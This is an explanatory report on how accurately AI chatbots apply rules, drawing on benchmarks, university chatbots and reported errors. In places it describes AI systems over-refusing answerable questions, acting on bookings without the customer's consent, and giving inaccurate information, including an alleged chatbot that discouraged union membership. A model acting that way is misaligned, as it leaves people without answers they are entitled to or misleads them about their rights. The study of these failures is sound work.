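Some errors in applying rules have little to do with complexity. In one example from *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a model had to decide whether someone could reclaim value-added tax on a computer that was only for private use. The rule it was given excluded such purchases. The model reasoned that the person was not eligible and that the answer should be negative, but its final answer was positive. In another example, the rule depended on a basketball team's total salary, which the question didn't give, so the model assumed a figure below the cap. A chatbot that assumed the parking permit was for a full year would make the same mistake.

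### τ-bench

Official chatbots may soon do more than explain rules, as the plans for America.gov show. *τ-bench* (2024) tests whether chatbots keep to a policy while carrying out requests. Its airline tasks give a chatbot a written policy, a database of bookings and tools for changing them. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the chatbot can't see. Each task is designed so that the policy permits only one outcome, and the test compares the final database with that outcome.

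*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces part of the airline policy. The chatbot must describe any change to a booking and get an explicit yes before making it. It must refuse requests that break the policy, and it may transfer a customer to a person only if the request is beyond what it can do. A chatbot therefore can't pass by refusing everything or handing every hard case to staff.

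*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, using the same supporting software for each. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54 percent, GPT-5 completed 30 percent and DeepSeek R1 completed 10 percent. These models have all had successors, so the 2025 figures may not reflect what an airline could offer now. With only 50 tasks, small differences between models mean little.

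The scoring can also hide policy violations. If a chatbot makes the right change without first getting the customer's approval, the final database looks correct and the task counts as a success. That customer might not mind, but others might want to hear the price before they agree.

### Legal and compliance tools

Sellers of legal software were early to promise that retrieval would end false answers. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that answered from the companies' own legal collections. The tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without those collections. These figures are for 2024 products, and the models available to such products have improved a lot since then.

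More recent results show how well models handle legal rules once they have the text. Xiao and Cai gave their three models 96 cases that ask for the tax due under US statutes. The published scoring software accepted only 8 or 9 answers from each model. The software deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. With this and a smaller fault corrected, each model got between 87 and 91 of the 96 cases right.

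The scoring accepts any answer within about 10 percent of the correct one, so the problem is further from solved than that result suggests. If the correct tax is $259,487, an answer of $240,000 passes. That margin may be acceptable in a test of legal reasoning, but a tax return needs a more accurate figure.

Results are weaker on ConditionalQA, a test in which models must answer questions from policy documents and state any conditions on the answers. In one example, a worker can always bring a colleague or trade union representative to a grievance meeting, but can bring a family member only if the employer's procedure allows it. Listing all three without that condition is an omission error. The three models scored between 47 and 59 percent for the answers alone. They lost some marks for replies in the wrong format, and the answer key contains mistakes, so the true rate of wrong answers is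 probably lower than these scores suggest.

Xiao and Cai also tested models that received the right rules along with misleading material. The models had to calculate how much of a bankrupt couple's property creditors could take. The benchmark supplied partly worked solutions, some of which counted an exemption once when the couple could claim it twice. Haiku got 50 of 69 cases right with these solutions, Gemma 65 and Luna 66, while all three got every case right without them. A chatbot could face a similar problem when it retrieves last year's limit alongside this year's, and the outdated limit could make some models less accurate.

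Compliance tests also have problems. In one benchmark, the task is to judge whether a recorded series of actions broke a policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical cases in which its creators had labeled some as violations and others as compliant. In another benchmark, a chatbot must tell managers whether their equipment budget is large enough. The scoring software gives full marks to a reply with the wrong answer, as long as the total cost is right. A company that relied on such a test could approve a chatbot that regularly tells managers their budget is large enough when it isn't.

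### What the remedies cost

The most natural remedy is to ask a clarifying question, as a clerk at the city's parking office would ask how long the permit lasts. GOV.UK Chat gained this ability after its first pilot. Shi and colleagues attributed about 23 percent of the failures they analyzed to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many chatbots assumed the customer meant credit cards.

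Asking a clarifying question makes the resident wait longer. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, which the Government Digital Service attributes to newer models that are more powerful but slower. If a clarifying question takes as long as an answer, the resident waits more than 20 seconds in total. That is still much faster than most helplines, but users in the tests were more satisfied when the team simulated quicker replies.

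A more serious limit is that the chatbot has to identify what to ask about. The question about the parking permit isn't vague. The permit's length matters only because of the exception, so if the search has missed the exception, nothing prompts the model to ask about the length.

Partial answers and abstention make sense when the search finds little of use. In the parking example, however, the search found a passage that matched the question very well, so nothing would signal to the chatbot that information was missing. A designer could make it decline more often, but most of the extra refusals would probably be to questions it could have answered. GOV.UK Chat already leaves 12 percent of the questions within its scope unanswered.

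Searching more thoroughly helps a little. Shi and colleagues let some chatbots open and search the bank's documents as files, the way a programmer would, instead of using a single search tool. Average success rose from about 17 to 19 percent, and the typical reply took 6.6 seconds longer. With this method, GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 to finish tasks but did only slightly better.

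Selecting passages by what the task requires, instead of by similarity alone, also shows some promise. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested this on 156 of RuleArena's basketball problems. The model DeepSeek-V4 solved 44.2 percent of them with about 21 selected rules and 39.7 percent with all 195. The difference is seven problems, so it could be chance, but the shorter selection takes less computation to process.

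It would be easier for the city to rewrite the page. If the sentence under "Refunds" read "If you cancel a permit that lasts more than six months, we will refund the full months left on it", no step in the pipeline could separate the rule from its exception. The change would also help people who read the page themselves. An editor could do this for parking permits in an afternoon, but doing it for 100,000 pages of government guidance would take years.

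One remedy is to write the rules as code. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), a language model translates a policy into a logical program once, in advance. A second model, which is not given the policy, extracts the facts from each question, such as the weight of each bag. Ordinary software then applies the program to those facts.

This worked very well for RuleArena's baggage fees. Three of the four models got between 94 and 100 percent right, while none got more than 38 percent by reading the rules and answering directly. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the direct answers averaged fewer than 70 tokens (short pieces of text), which leaves little room to work out a fee. But the method also used about a tenth as many tokens per question, and rewording the questions or making the customer sound frustrated hardly affected it.

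On income tax, however, all four models scored 31 percent, well below what the 2026 models scored on the same problems by reading the rules. Four different models are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes by chance, so the fault is probably in the program they shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the translation doesn't guarantee complete coverage of a policy and that some of their programs have known gaps. If the translation omits an exception, everyone who uses the program is affected until someone notices, but a single correction then fixes the problem for all of them.

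Testing the program's answers may not reveal such a fault. Xiao and Cai describe a program for a tax case in which Alice supports her father, Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for each of them. The program counted Bob twice and left out Alice, but the total was still the correct $4,000, so it passed. The same program would give a taxpayer with no dependents no exemption. The institution therefore needs someone who understands both the law and the code to review each rule, and again whenever the rule changes.

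An institution that turns its rules into code also has to settle questions the rules leave open. American's policy didn't make clear which of several bags counts as the free one, which sometimes changed the price. Nair and colleagues had their program choose the cheapest result for the passenger. An airline might prefer a different reading, and would have to choose one before its chatbot could give a single price. Code adds little when a rule depends on judgment. The programs did no better than the models alone on workplace rules such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, because the hard part is deciding what happened.

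Even a perfect program can fail to apply the exception if it lacks a fact. The city's program might grant a refund for any canceled permit except a short-stay permit, and define a short-stay permit as one of six months or less. The kind of logic that Nair and colleagues use treats an exception as absent unless the facts establish it. The resident never mentioned the permit's length, so the program would grant the refund. Unlike a search index, though, the program contains a list of the facts its rules depend on. The city could have the chatbot check that list before answering and ask for the missing length.

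## Chatbots for university regulations

Universities often have several versions of the same rule in force at once, which makes it harder to put a rule and its exception in one sentence, as a city can on its parking page. *REBot* (Ma, La and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for the regulations of Can Tho University in Vietnam. When asked about the foreign language requirement for graduation, the chatbot replies that students from cohort 45 onward need a certificate at level 3 of the national six-level scale. Students from cohort 44 or earlier need a French certificate at level 2 or above, or an equivalent in English. A chatbot that gave only the newer rule would probably be right for most current students but wrong for the older cohorts, who are closest to graduating.

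At Korea University's College of Informatics, requirements also depend on which of the three departments a student belongs to and whether the student has an intensive major, a double major or a convergence program. For *hoBIT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 515 sources of information from the college: 3 PDFs of regulations and orientation material, 89 web pages, 137 notices and 286 answers to frequently asked questions. When a requirement changes, someone has to correct every page that repeats it, and any page they miss will contradict the regulations.

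*Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) reports that 72 percent of students surveyed at the University of South Carolina in 2023 had trouble finding accurate information about policies. Advisers took one or two days to answer an email, and students waited two to seven days to see an adviser in office hours. Applicants have to learn the rules of every university on their list. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) notes that some universities require test scores while others ignore them, and that such policies change often.

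### Asking who the student is

The College of Informatics already has a chatbot, hoBIT, which returns prewritten answers. Kim and colleagues built a new version that searches the college's documents and asks for the student's details when it needs them. A language model labels each passage in advance with the students it applies to, by department, major type, year of study, admission year and enrollment status. These labels indicate when hoBIT needs to ask for a detail, whereas the parking chatbot had nothing to prompt it to ask how long the permit lasted.

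Suppose a student asks about courses for their major. The chatbot asks for their department and admission year, then runs a search. The labels on the passages it finds show that the curriculum also depends on the type of major, so it asks about that too. It then searches again, discards passages meant for other students and answers. Two students who entered the same department in the same year can therefore get different but correct answers to the same question. About a quarter of questions need this second round of clarification and search.

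The researchers tested the system on 1,800 questions and 60 invented student profiles. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for "grounded correctness":

| Method | Profile not supplied | Profile supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary search by similarity | 0.292 | 0.617 |
| New hoBIT, with labeled passages | 0.625 | 0.676 |

When the profile wasn't supplied, the new hoBIT could ask for it, but the ordinary search had to answer without it. Most of the improvement comes from knowing the profile. Adding it to the question more than doubled the ordinary search's score, and the labels added only about 0.06 more. A university could probably get much of the benefit by having students fill in a short form before their first question.

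The search returned the right source among the first ten passages 87 percent of the time with the profile, but only 5 percent without it. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers kept all personal details out of the questions. A real student might include some, such as "I started data science in 2023."

The scores don't give the share of answers that were right. Kim and colleagues combined two measures, one for whether the answer was correct and one for whether it cited the right source:

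$$\text{grounded correctness} = \sqrt{\text{answer correctness} \times \text{source match}}$$

For the ordinary search, the average source match was 0.217 without the profile and 0.723 with it. Answer correctness rose from about 0.39 to 0.53 if the researchers applied the formula to the averages, and would be somewhat higher if they applied it to each answer separately. Either way, a large part of the improvement is in citing the right document.

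The chatbot scored 0.39 on answer correctness even though it rarely found the right source. This may be partly because a third of the questions ask for confirmation of a rule. For these, the scoring checks only the yes-or-no answer, so a chatbot that guessed would often get credit.

The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so a current one would probably score higher. But no model can work out someone's admission year from a question that doesn't mention it. A chatbot can instead state every version of the rule, as REBot did for the two groups of cohorts. That works well for two versions, but a student would struggle to pick the right one from a long list of curricula.

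Students can also enter the wrong details, and hoBIT doesn't check them. According to the University of Cincinnati's *UC Chatbot*, the university has linked its chatbot to its student information system, so students who log in get answers based on their own records. This should prevent mistakes about the admission year, though it gives the chatbot access to private data.

### Refusing to give personal advice

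Carolina Guide, a chatbot at the University of South Carolina, is designed not to handle student records or other personal data, give personal recommendations such as which courses to take, or speculate about whether a petition will succeed. It sorts each question and blocks prohibited ones before searching. For the rest, it finds passages, drafts an answer and checks the draft for violations. Ordinary software then adds the citations from the database, so the model can't invent a source. If the chatbot refuses a question, it may suggest a related one it can answer.

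Some universities already run chatbots with similar limits. The University of Illinois' chatbot for tuition payments can tell students when tuition is due but can't determine how much they owe or address "complex, personal situations", according to the university's *What is the Bursar Bot?*.

Torkian and Zhou tested Carolina Guide's refusals with 30 questions. It refused 12 of the 14 unsafe ones, or 86 percent, and answered 14 of the 15 harmless ones, or 93 percent. They excluded the remaining question because the search found nothing relevant. With so few questions, one more failure to refuse would have lowered the refusal rate to 79 percent.

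Of the two misses, the one that matters more to someone asking about a rule involved a question about the university's Aiken campus. The chatbot retrieved material from the Columbia campus and failed to detect the mismatch. This was the only question of its kind, so the test shows that Carolina Guide usually declines to recommend courses but provides little evidence of whether it gives students the rules of their own campus.

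The researchers also asked 90 questions about the policies of six departments, covered by 16 documents. An experienced adviser graded the passages that the search returned. The top passage was relevant for 89 of the questions, but the search found a passage with the highest grade for only 12. Torkian and Zhou say this is because few passages answer a question exhaustively. A relevant passage may therefore leave out an exception that applies to the student.

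This test measured the search and didn't grade the answers. In a separate check of 20 answers with at least one citation, reviewers found no unsupported claims. That is encouraging, but if one in ten answers contained such a claim, a sample of 20 would still show none about 12 percent of the time. An answer can also leave out an exception to a rule even when every claim in it is supported.

Refusing to give personal advice makes sense when a student asks "Should I drop chemistry?", but it doesn't help with "What do I need to graduate?", which is a question about the rules even though the answer depends on the student.

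### Linking rules, and choosing between them

REBot is designed to handle rules that depend on other passages. It has an ordinary search index and a knowledge graph, which records relations between things the regulations mention. When a student asks a question, the software sorts it into a category such as graduation, searches the index and the part of the graph for that category, and gives the model the passages and relations it finds.

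In the parking example, the graph might record that a short-stay permit lasts six months or less. If the search found the passage about short-stay permits, the model would also receive the definition, even if the page of definitions ranked too low to be retrieved.

The graph improved REBot's measured performance very little. On about 1,300 questions, REBot's best F1 score was 98.89 percent with the graph and 98.67 percent without it, and the difference in accuracy was about four questions. The graph also added about two seconds to each answer, and Ma and colleagues found that it sometimes brought in so much context that answers became incoherent or inaccurate.

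REBot could score near 99 percent without having mastered the regulations, because nearly a third of the questions were about other matters and the score depends on a similarity threshold. The version with the graph scored 98.89 at a threshold of 0.6, but 91.05 at 0.8. The score of the version without the graph changed in the same way, so the threshold probably sets how closely a reply must resemble the expected answer. If so, a reply with the wrong deadline might pass, because "the end of week 6" and "the end of week 3" are very similar texts. Ma and colleagues plan to add exceptions and more detailed requirements to their data, which suggests that the current test contains few of them.

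A graph doesn't show which source to believe when two disagree. The new hoBIT removes expired notices and keeps stable documents, such as regulations, separate from notices. For questions where timing matters, it takes most of its passages from notices and favors recent ones, using a score that halves every 90 days. A 270-day-old notice therefore gets an eighth of the score of a new one, even if it announces a rule for the whole academic year. A notice also doesn't override the regulations just because it is recent.

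The 1,800 questions don't test any of this, because the researchers left the notices out of the search. None of the four systems appears to have been tested on cases where official sources contradict each other.

### When the answer is grounded but wrong

Students at MacEwan University in Canada developed Schedulater, an app for requesting and arranging deferred exams. Its chatbot, JAMN Bot, answers questions about the process. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran the bot on Llama 3.2 3B. This model is small enough for a university to host itself, which keeps students' questions away from outside companies.

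Three people scored the chatbot's answers to 43 questions for groundedness and correctness, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages were 1.63 for groundedness and 1.24 for correctness. On the ten questions about exam deferrals, every answer got full marks for groundedness, but correctness averaged 1.37. The documents supported these answers, so they probably lost marks for leaving something out or missing the point of the question.

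Better search wouldn't have fixed most of these errors. The documents came to only ten passages, and the software gave the model six of them for each question it searched on. For 32 of the 36 questions answerable from the documents, those six included one with the answer.

A stronger model would help, and so would running the small one at full precision. The chatbot used a compressed version to save computing power, and correctness rose to 1.43 when the researchers switched to the full version through an online service. They also changed some of the surrounding software, so compression may not account for the whole difference.

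The researchers also had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. It gave the compressed version 1.44 for correctness, compared with 1.24 from human graders, and its scores showed a much smaller improvement from the switch. A university that chose the cheaper version and relied on automatic grading could therefore miss much of the loss in accuracy.

These results show how a small model handles a tidy set of rules. Farinas and colleagues wrote the documents themselves, and the rules are only "loosely inspired" by MacEwan's actual policy. Real regulations would be longer and less consistent.

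### How good is the evidence?

The four evaluations differ in size and in who wrote the questions:

| System | Test questions | Where the questions came from | Student participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carolina Guide | 90 on policy, 30 on refusals | A set developed while the researchers tuned the system | None |
| hoBIT | 1,800 | A language model, with guidance from the academic affairs office | 48 students compared answers |
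| REBot | About 1,300 | Mostly official websites, with answers by support staff | None |
| JAMN Bot | 43 | A set made for the app, with handwritten answers | None reported beyond the student developers |

hoBIT's test is the largest, but its 1,800 questions are not very varied. They combine 60 profiles with ten subjects and three ways of asking. The profiles differ in department, admission year and year of study, and they fall under only eight versions of the curriculum. If the curriculum determines the answer, the test covers about 80 different answers. Kim and colleagues did check the subjects against records of 3,058 past conversations, so the questions are probably about things that students want to know.

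In the study with students, participants compared answers from the new hoBIT with answers from a chatbot that used ordinary search and didn't know the profile. They preferred hoBIT 354 times and the other chatbot 61 times, with 55 ties. The preference was strongest for questions about graduation requirements and credits. But everyone judged the same ten questions, most of them for someone in another department or year, and the study recorded only which answer they liked better, so a clear answer with the wrong number of credits could still be preferred.

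Carolina Guide's developers adjusted the system while they were building the test, which tends to raise the score. They checked 40 more questions afterward and got similar results, but they recommend a fully independent test. They also conclude that users care more about being able to verify an answer than about its polish, although no users took part in the evaluation.

None of the researchers weighted wrong answers by the harm they could cause, so giving the wrong room for an exam can lower a chatbot's score as much as giving the wrong deadline for requesting a deferral.

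### Errors that students have encountered

The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) describes errors that reporters found in community college chatbots. The chatbot at East Los Angeles College named a former president as the current one and gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office. Fresno City College's chatbot listed incorrect locations and hours. A student there got accurate information about free food only after making a typo, and the reporters got the same result when they made the same typo.

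In the most serious example, reporters asked the East Los Angeles chatbot in Spanish whether they needed a Social Security number to enroll. It told them to visit the registrar's office to update their number. When they asked in English, it replied about financial aid instead. An applicant without a number could easily conclude from the Spanish reply that they needed one, although neither reply states a false requirement.

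The Los Angeles district's chatbot relies on a library of questions and answers that staff review once or twice a year, so these weren't failures of a current language model. An official told The Markup that people whose question isn't in the library don't get an answer "or they won't get an accurate answer".

Santa Monica College's chatbot, which uses ChatGPT and reads the college's website, answered most questions well. Its answer about mental health counseling initially omitted the campus wellness center, but this was later fixed. Money probably doesn't explain the difference in quality. Santa Monica pays $57,000 a year, while the Los Angeles district has approved about $3.8 million for nine colleges from 2021 to 2029, or a little over $50,000 per college each year.

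Other complaints are about missing answers. A University of Missouri student asked the university's chatbot, Roary, four questions about campus life, including when spring break starts, and each time it only suggested a web page, according to The Maneater's *Roary needs significant improvements for it to be a valuable AI assistant*.

In January 2026, a union filed an unfair labor practice charge over BearGPT, a chatbot that answers employment questions for the human resources department at the University of California, Berkeley. UAW 4811's *Unfair Labor Practice Charges* alleges that the university used the chatbot to discourage union membership. The union also says that BearGPT gave inaccurate information about union rights and dues, according to Ombuds Blog's *Maybe AI Chatbots Won't Replace Ombuds* (2026), which summarizes a report in the student newspaper. These allegations concern employees'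 rights rather than academic rules.

There appears to be no well-documented public case of a student or applicant suffering a loss because a university's own chatbot gave them a false deadline, fee or requirement. A Chinese court has ruled on a chatbot's false statement about a university campus, but a company ran that chatbot.

### Why there may be more errors than reports

The lack of cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare. An applicant who doesn't apply because of a wrong answer is unlikely to complain. A student who misses a deadline for the same reason may blame themselves for misunderstanding the rule. If they do complain, the university can grant an exception or refund a fee without any public record.

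The California errors became public because reporters went looking for them. The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the colleges, *California Colleges' AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Information, Frustrating Students* (2026), from the same week as the press investigation. A monitor that relies on news reports will miss errors known only to a student and the registrar.

*AI agents in communication with applicants and students*, guidance from the Czech university AMU, warns that a chatbot can give the impression that an exception to a rule exists when it doesn't. People usually treat the chatbot's answers as official, so the university then has to explain the mistake and repair the damage.

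The new hoBIT deletes a student's profile at the end of the session. This protects the student's privacy, but it could make it impossible to tell later whether the chatbot chose the wrong rule or the student entered the wrong admission year.

A university could look for these errors by asking everyone who files a late petition where they learned the deadline. If someone names the chatbot, staff could compare that person's account with the chatbot's records. Carolina Guide logs every step from the question to the answer, so its staff could also find where the mistake happened.

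## Whether models put general norms in place of local rules

When a university's chatbot gives students wrong deadlines, staff can check what the wrong answers have in common. Suppose students can withdraw from a course until week 6, and the chatbot has given twelve of them a different date. If the dates are scattered between week 2 and week 14, the chatbot is simply unreliable. If ten of them are week 10, a common limit at other universities, the chatbot has probably been giving students that rule instead of the local one.

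Under the norm-substitution hypothesis, models make more errors when the local rule differs from the general norm, and their wrong answers tend to match the norm. The evidence has to support both claims, because unusual rules may also be longer or worse explained than ordinary ones. That would raise the error rate at unusual institutions without making the wrong answers tend to match the norm.

The natural measure is:

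$$\text{norm-substitution rate} = \frac{\text{answers that state the general norm}}{\text{questions where the local rule differs from the norm}}$$

Questions where the local rule matches the norm can't show whether a model has put one in place of the other, because the norm is then the correct answer. Researchers also have to establish the norm before they see the model's answers. Otherwise almost any wrong answer could pass for a norm, because some institution probably has that rule.

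It makes sense to measure how often models substitute general norms for local rules both with and without the text of the local rule in the prompt. A high rate without the text would show that models rely on general norms when they don't know the rule, and a university could lower it by giving the model the right page. Even a 5 percent rate would be worrying if the text was in the prompt, because better search can't help a model that already has the rule.

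### What other explanations predict

A wrong answer can match the norm for other reasons. These explanations predict different patterns of errors:

| Explanation | What the wrong answers state | Where the errors concentrate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm substitution | The usual rule elsewhere | Unusual rules, including ones that have never changed |
| The search missed the passage | Anything, including the norm | Rules that are hard to find; the errors stop when someone supplies the passage |
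| The source was out of date | The institution's own former rule | Rules that changed recently |
| The model followed the user's assumption | Whatever the question implied | Leading questions; the errors change with the wording |

A failed search and a general norm can both contribute to the same wrong answer, since the search can explain why the model didn't have the local rule and the norm explains what it wrote instead. Errors from an outdated source are often easier to distinguish from errors caused by a general norm. For example, the wrong deadline that most assistants gave for confirming a signature in Arizona was the state's own earlier rule, so it probably came from old pages.

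If a chatbot lacks a detail about the user, such as a student's admission year, and gives the rule that applies to most people, its answer can also look like a general norm put in place of a local rule.

### Nevada's registration deadline

In January 2024, election officials and AI experts met at Columbia University to test five models on questions from voters. The test was part of the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study. Four of the five models wrongly answered that Nevadans could not register in the last weeks before an election, according to *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’* (Burke, 2024). Nevada has allowed people to register on Election Day since 2019.

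The result fits the hypothesis, since many states close registration weeks before an election. But an outdated source could also explain it. Nevada didn't have same-day registration before 2019, so a model could get the same wrong answer from an old page about Nevada or a current page about a stricter state.

North Dakota would have been a better test. It has had no voter registration since 1951, so a model that gave a registration deadline for the state could hardly have taken it from an old North Dakota page.

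A failed search is unlikely to be the main cause in Nevada, because the testers sent their questions through the developers' interfaces and the models probably answered from memory. An assumption in the user's question is harder to rule out, because Burke doesn't give the wording. Asking "What is the deadline to register in Nevada?" suggests that registration closes before the election, unlike asking "Can I register on Election Day?"

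The number of errors is also weak evidence that models substitute general norms for local rules. Workshop participants rated more than half of all replies inaccurate. If each model had an even chance of getting Nevada wrong, at least four of the five would do so about 19 percent of the time. If the question is whether people can still register in the last weeks before an election, the only wrong answer is no, so every error matches the rules of stricter states, whatever its cause.

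Testers at the same workshop also asked whether people could vote by text message in California. Llama 2 replied that they could, through a service called "Vote by Text" that doesn't exist, and Mixtral also got this wrong. A model that fell back on the general norm would have been right, because Americans don't normally vote by text, so the user's assumption explains this error much better.

These models are long out of date. The 2026 voting study suggests that current models are less likely to go along with a user's assumption, since they affirmed only about 1 percent of the false claims in its English-language leading questions. But those were mostly well-known claims about election fraud, and a model might still accept a less obvious mistake about a deadline.

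New York City's chatbot wrongly said that restaurants could refuse cash. That is the usual rule elsewhere in the United States, but it was also the city's own rule until 2020, so the error could have come from either the general norm or an outdated local rule.

### A law school in Alaska

The Alaska Court System spent more than a year building the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot about probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. The developers meant it to answer only from its own collection of documents. But according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), when the team asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested looking at the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, although the state has no law school.

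The report is well sourced, since it comes from Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts who worked on the project. The error happened during testing, and the court system didn't release AVA until January 2026 (Court Leader's Advantage Podcast, 2026), so there is no reason to think the error misled a grieving family.

This case fits the hypothesis better than the Nevada case does. An outdated source is a poor explanation, because Alaska has never had a law school of its own. The question didn't mention law schools, so AVA wasn't following the user's assumption. Every other state has at least one law school, so advice to try the nearest one would be reasonable almost anywhere else.

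A failed search may still be part of the explanation. If AVA's documents didn't list sources of legal help, or the search didn't find the list, the model had to decline or answer from memory. Tom Martin, the lawyer who built the chatbot, worked extensively to restrict it to the relevant parts of the court's probate documents. This restriction would help if the model was departing from text it had, but it wouldn't supply an answer missing from the documents.

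The case is also only one answer, and it concerns a fact rather than a rule. Souza said the team had trouble with hallucinations "regardless of the model", but that doesn't mean every model invented the law school.

AVA's final test was too small to show much about whether the chatbot puts general norms in place of local rules. The team wrote 91 questions, found that checking the answers took too long, and cut the list to 16. If AVA stated the general norm for one in ten questions about unusual Alaskan rules, a test of 16 such questions would still have a 19 percent chance of showing no such error. The actual list also included basic questions, so the chance of missing the problem would have been higher.

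### When a model's memory conflicts with the text

Experiments can remove some of these ambiguities by giving the model a text that contradicts what it would otherwise say. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked six models each question without any text, then again with a passage that contained the answer. They also put errors, ranging from subtle to absurd, into copies of the passages.

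For example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of a drug from memory as 20 milligrams, when the correct figure was 30. Given a passage with the correct figure, it changed its answer to 30. When the passage listed 45 instead, it answered 45, but when the passage listed 300, it went back to 20.

The most relevant questions were those where the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, as with a local rule that the model doesn't know. On these, the models gave the passage's answer 79 to 90 percent of the time and repeated their own wrong answer only 4 to 7 percent of the time. The remaining replies matched neither.

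The opposite error was much more common. When the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong, the rate at which models adopted the passage's wrong answer ranged from 31 percent for Claude Opus to 63 percent for GPT-3.5. Models in 2024 therefore already relied more on the text than on their memory, which counts against a strong form of the claim that they put general norms in place of local rules.

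Models might still put a general norm in place of a local rule that differs greatly from it. In the experiment, they were less likely to accept a figure the further it was from their own answer, and less likely to give up an answer they had assigned a high probability. A model might therefore accept a withdrawal deadline in week 9 but treat one in week 2 as a mistake. GPT-4 also relied more on its memory when the prompt invited it to use its own judgment than when it was told to adhere strictly to the text.

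Retrieval usually returns several passages, so Wu and colleagues also added four related documents to each prompt. Claude Opus then gave the correct passage's answer 78 percent of the time, down from 90 percent. Most of the additional errors matched neither the passage nor the model's own wrong answer. Such replies rose from 6 to 16 percent, while replies that repeated the model's own wrong answer rose from 4 to 7 percent.

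Newer models follow the text they are given even more closely. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 trivia questions, such as who directed a film, and put a false one-sentence answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so 98 percent.

The models accepted the contradicting sentence less often if they had already answered from memory. When Jeripity Venkata had them answer first and then presented the sentence as a new source, Claude accepted it 85 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 84 percent. For the best-known subjects, the rates were 72 and 71 percent.

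Resisting the new sentence was right in that experiment because the sentence was false, but resisting a local rule would be wrong. Suppose a student asks a general-purpose assistant about the deadline for withdrawing, and it answers "week 10" from memory. The student then pastes in the university's regulations, which set the deadline at week 6. A general norm is like a famous film in that the model has encountered it many times, so a current model seems most likely to stick to the norm in a case like this. However, the model might give more weight to official regulations than to a bare sentence, which the experiment didn't test.

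Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, and all five did so essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the document between 6 and 71 percent of the time. GOV.UK Chat's instruction to use only official guidance should therefore protect it well against substituting general norms for local rules when the search finds the right passage.

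The effect of a conflict depends on the task, and a rulebook is harder to read than one sentence about a film. *Task Matters* (2025) describes earlier findings that models tend to rely on common knowledge and to choose answers that more documents support. Both tendencies would make a model more likely to answer with the general norm if a search returned one page from the student's own university and four from other universities.

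### What happens with legal texts

Legal experiments also suggest that models tend to rely on the text they are given. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested seven models on 1,127 questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another. They altered the supplied texts, for example by changing the date on which a law took effect or the places it covered. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading text, but they still relied too much on the altered versions, and larger models did so more.

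A model that relies on any official-looking text does the opposite of substituting general norms for local rules. It will follow an unusual local rule, but it will also follow last year's version of that rule or another city's rule.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a Thai benchmark, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which gave 13 models the facts of decided court cases and the relevant sections of law. It ran each case once with the law in force when the court decided it and once with the current law.

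In a 2014 case, a woman claimed a payment from the Social Security Fund after her sister died without a spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary. The court rejected the claim because the law at the time did not include siblings. Parliament later added them. A model answered no when given the old text and yes when given the current text.

The current text lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 10, by 0.45 points on the 428 items where an amendment had changed the rule. It made no difference on the 331 items where only the wording had changed, and scores differed by 0.01 on items with no change. The models were therefore responding to the content of the rule rather than to unfamiliar wording.

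A loss of 0.45 points is larger than it may seem, because the scores were already low. Even with the right sections, no model averaged more than 5.8. The score covers both the reasoning and the verdict.

This experiment shows how an outdated source harms a model's answers. It can't show whether models replace an unusual rule with a common one, because Akarajaradwong and colleagues didn't classify either version of a law as the norm. Most of the 13 models also recalled almost no Thai law without help, so they remembered little that could conflict with the text.

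### Questions whose answer depends on the place

Another approach is to ask the same question about many places. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, compiled 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in more than 50 US states and territories. They took the answers from a database that legal researchers had built by looking up the same questions about eviction in each jurisdiction. They then tested two small models with different amounts of help:

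| Model | No text | Text found by a search | Correct statute supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 70% | 75% |

Both models did much better with the statute, but even then they got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Zheng and colleagues didn't sort the wrong answers by whether they matched the rule in most states.

GPT-4o mini scored 48 percent when it was given no text. A model that always gave the majority answer to each yes-or-no question would score at least 50 percent, because that answer is right in at least half of the places. If the majority answer is right for 75 percent of the questions, for example, stating the norm could account for errors on at most 25 percent of them, but GPT-4o mini was wrong on 52 percent. More than half of its errors would then have gone against the majority rule, unless the scoring counted many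 evasive replies as wrong. GPT-4o mini may not have known what most states do.

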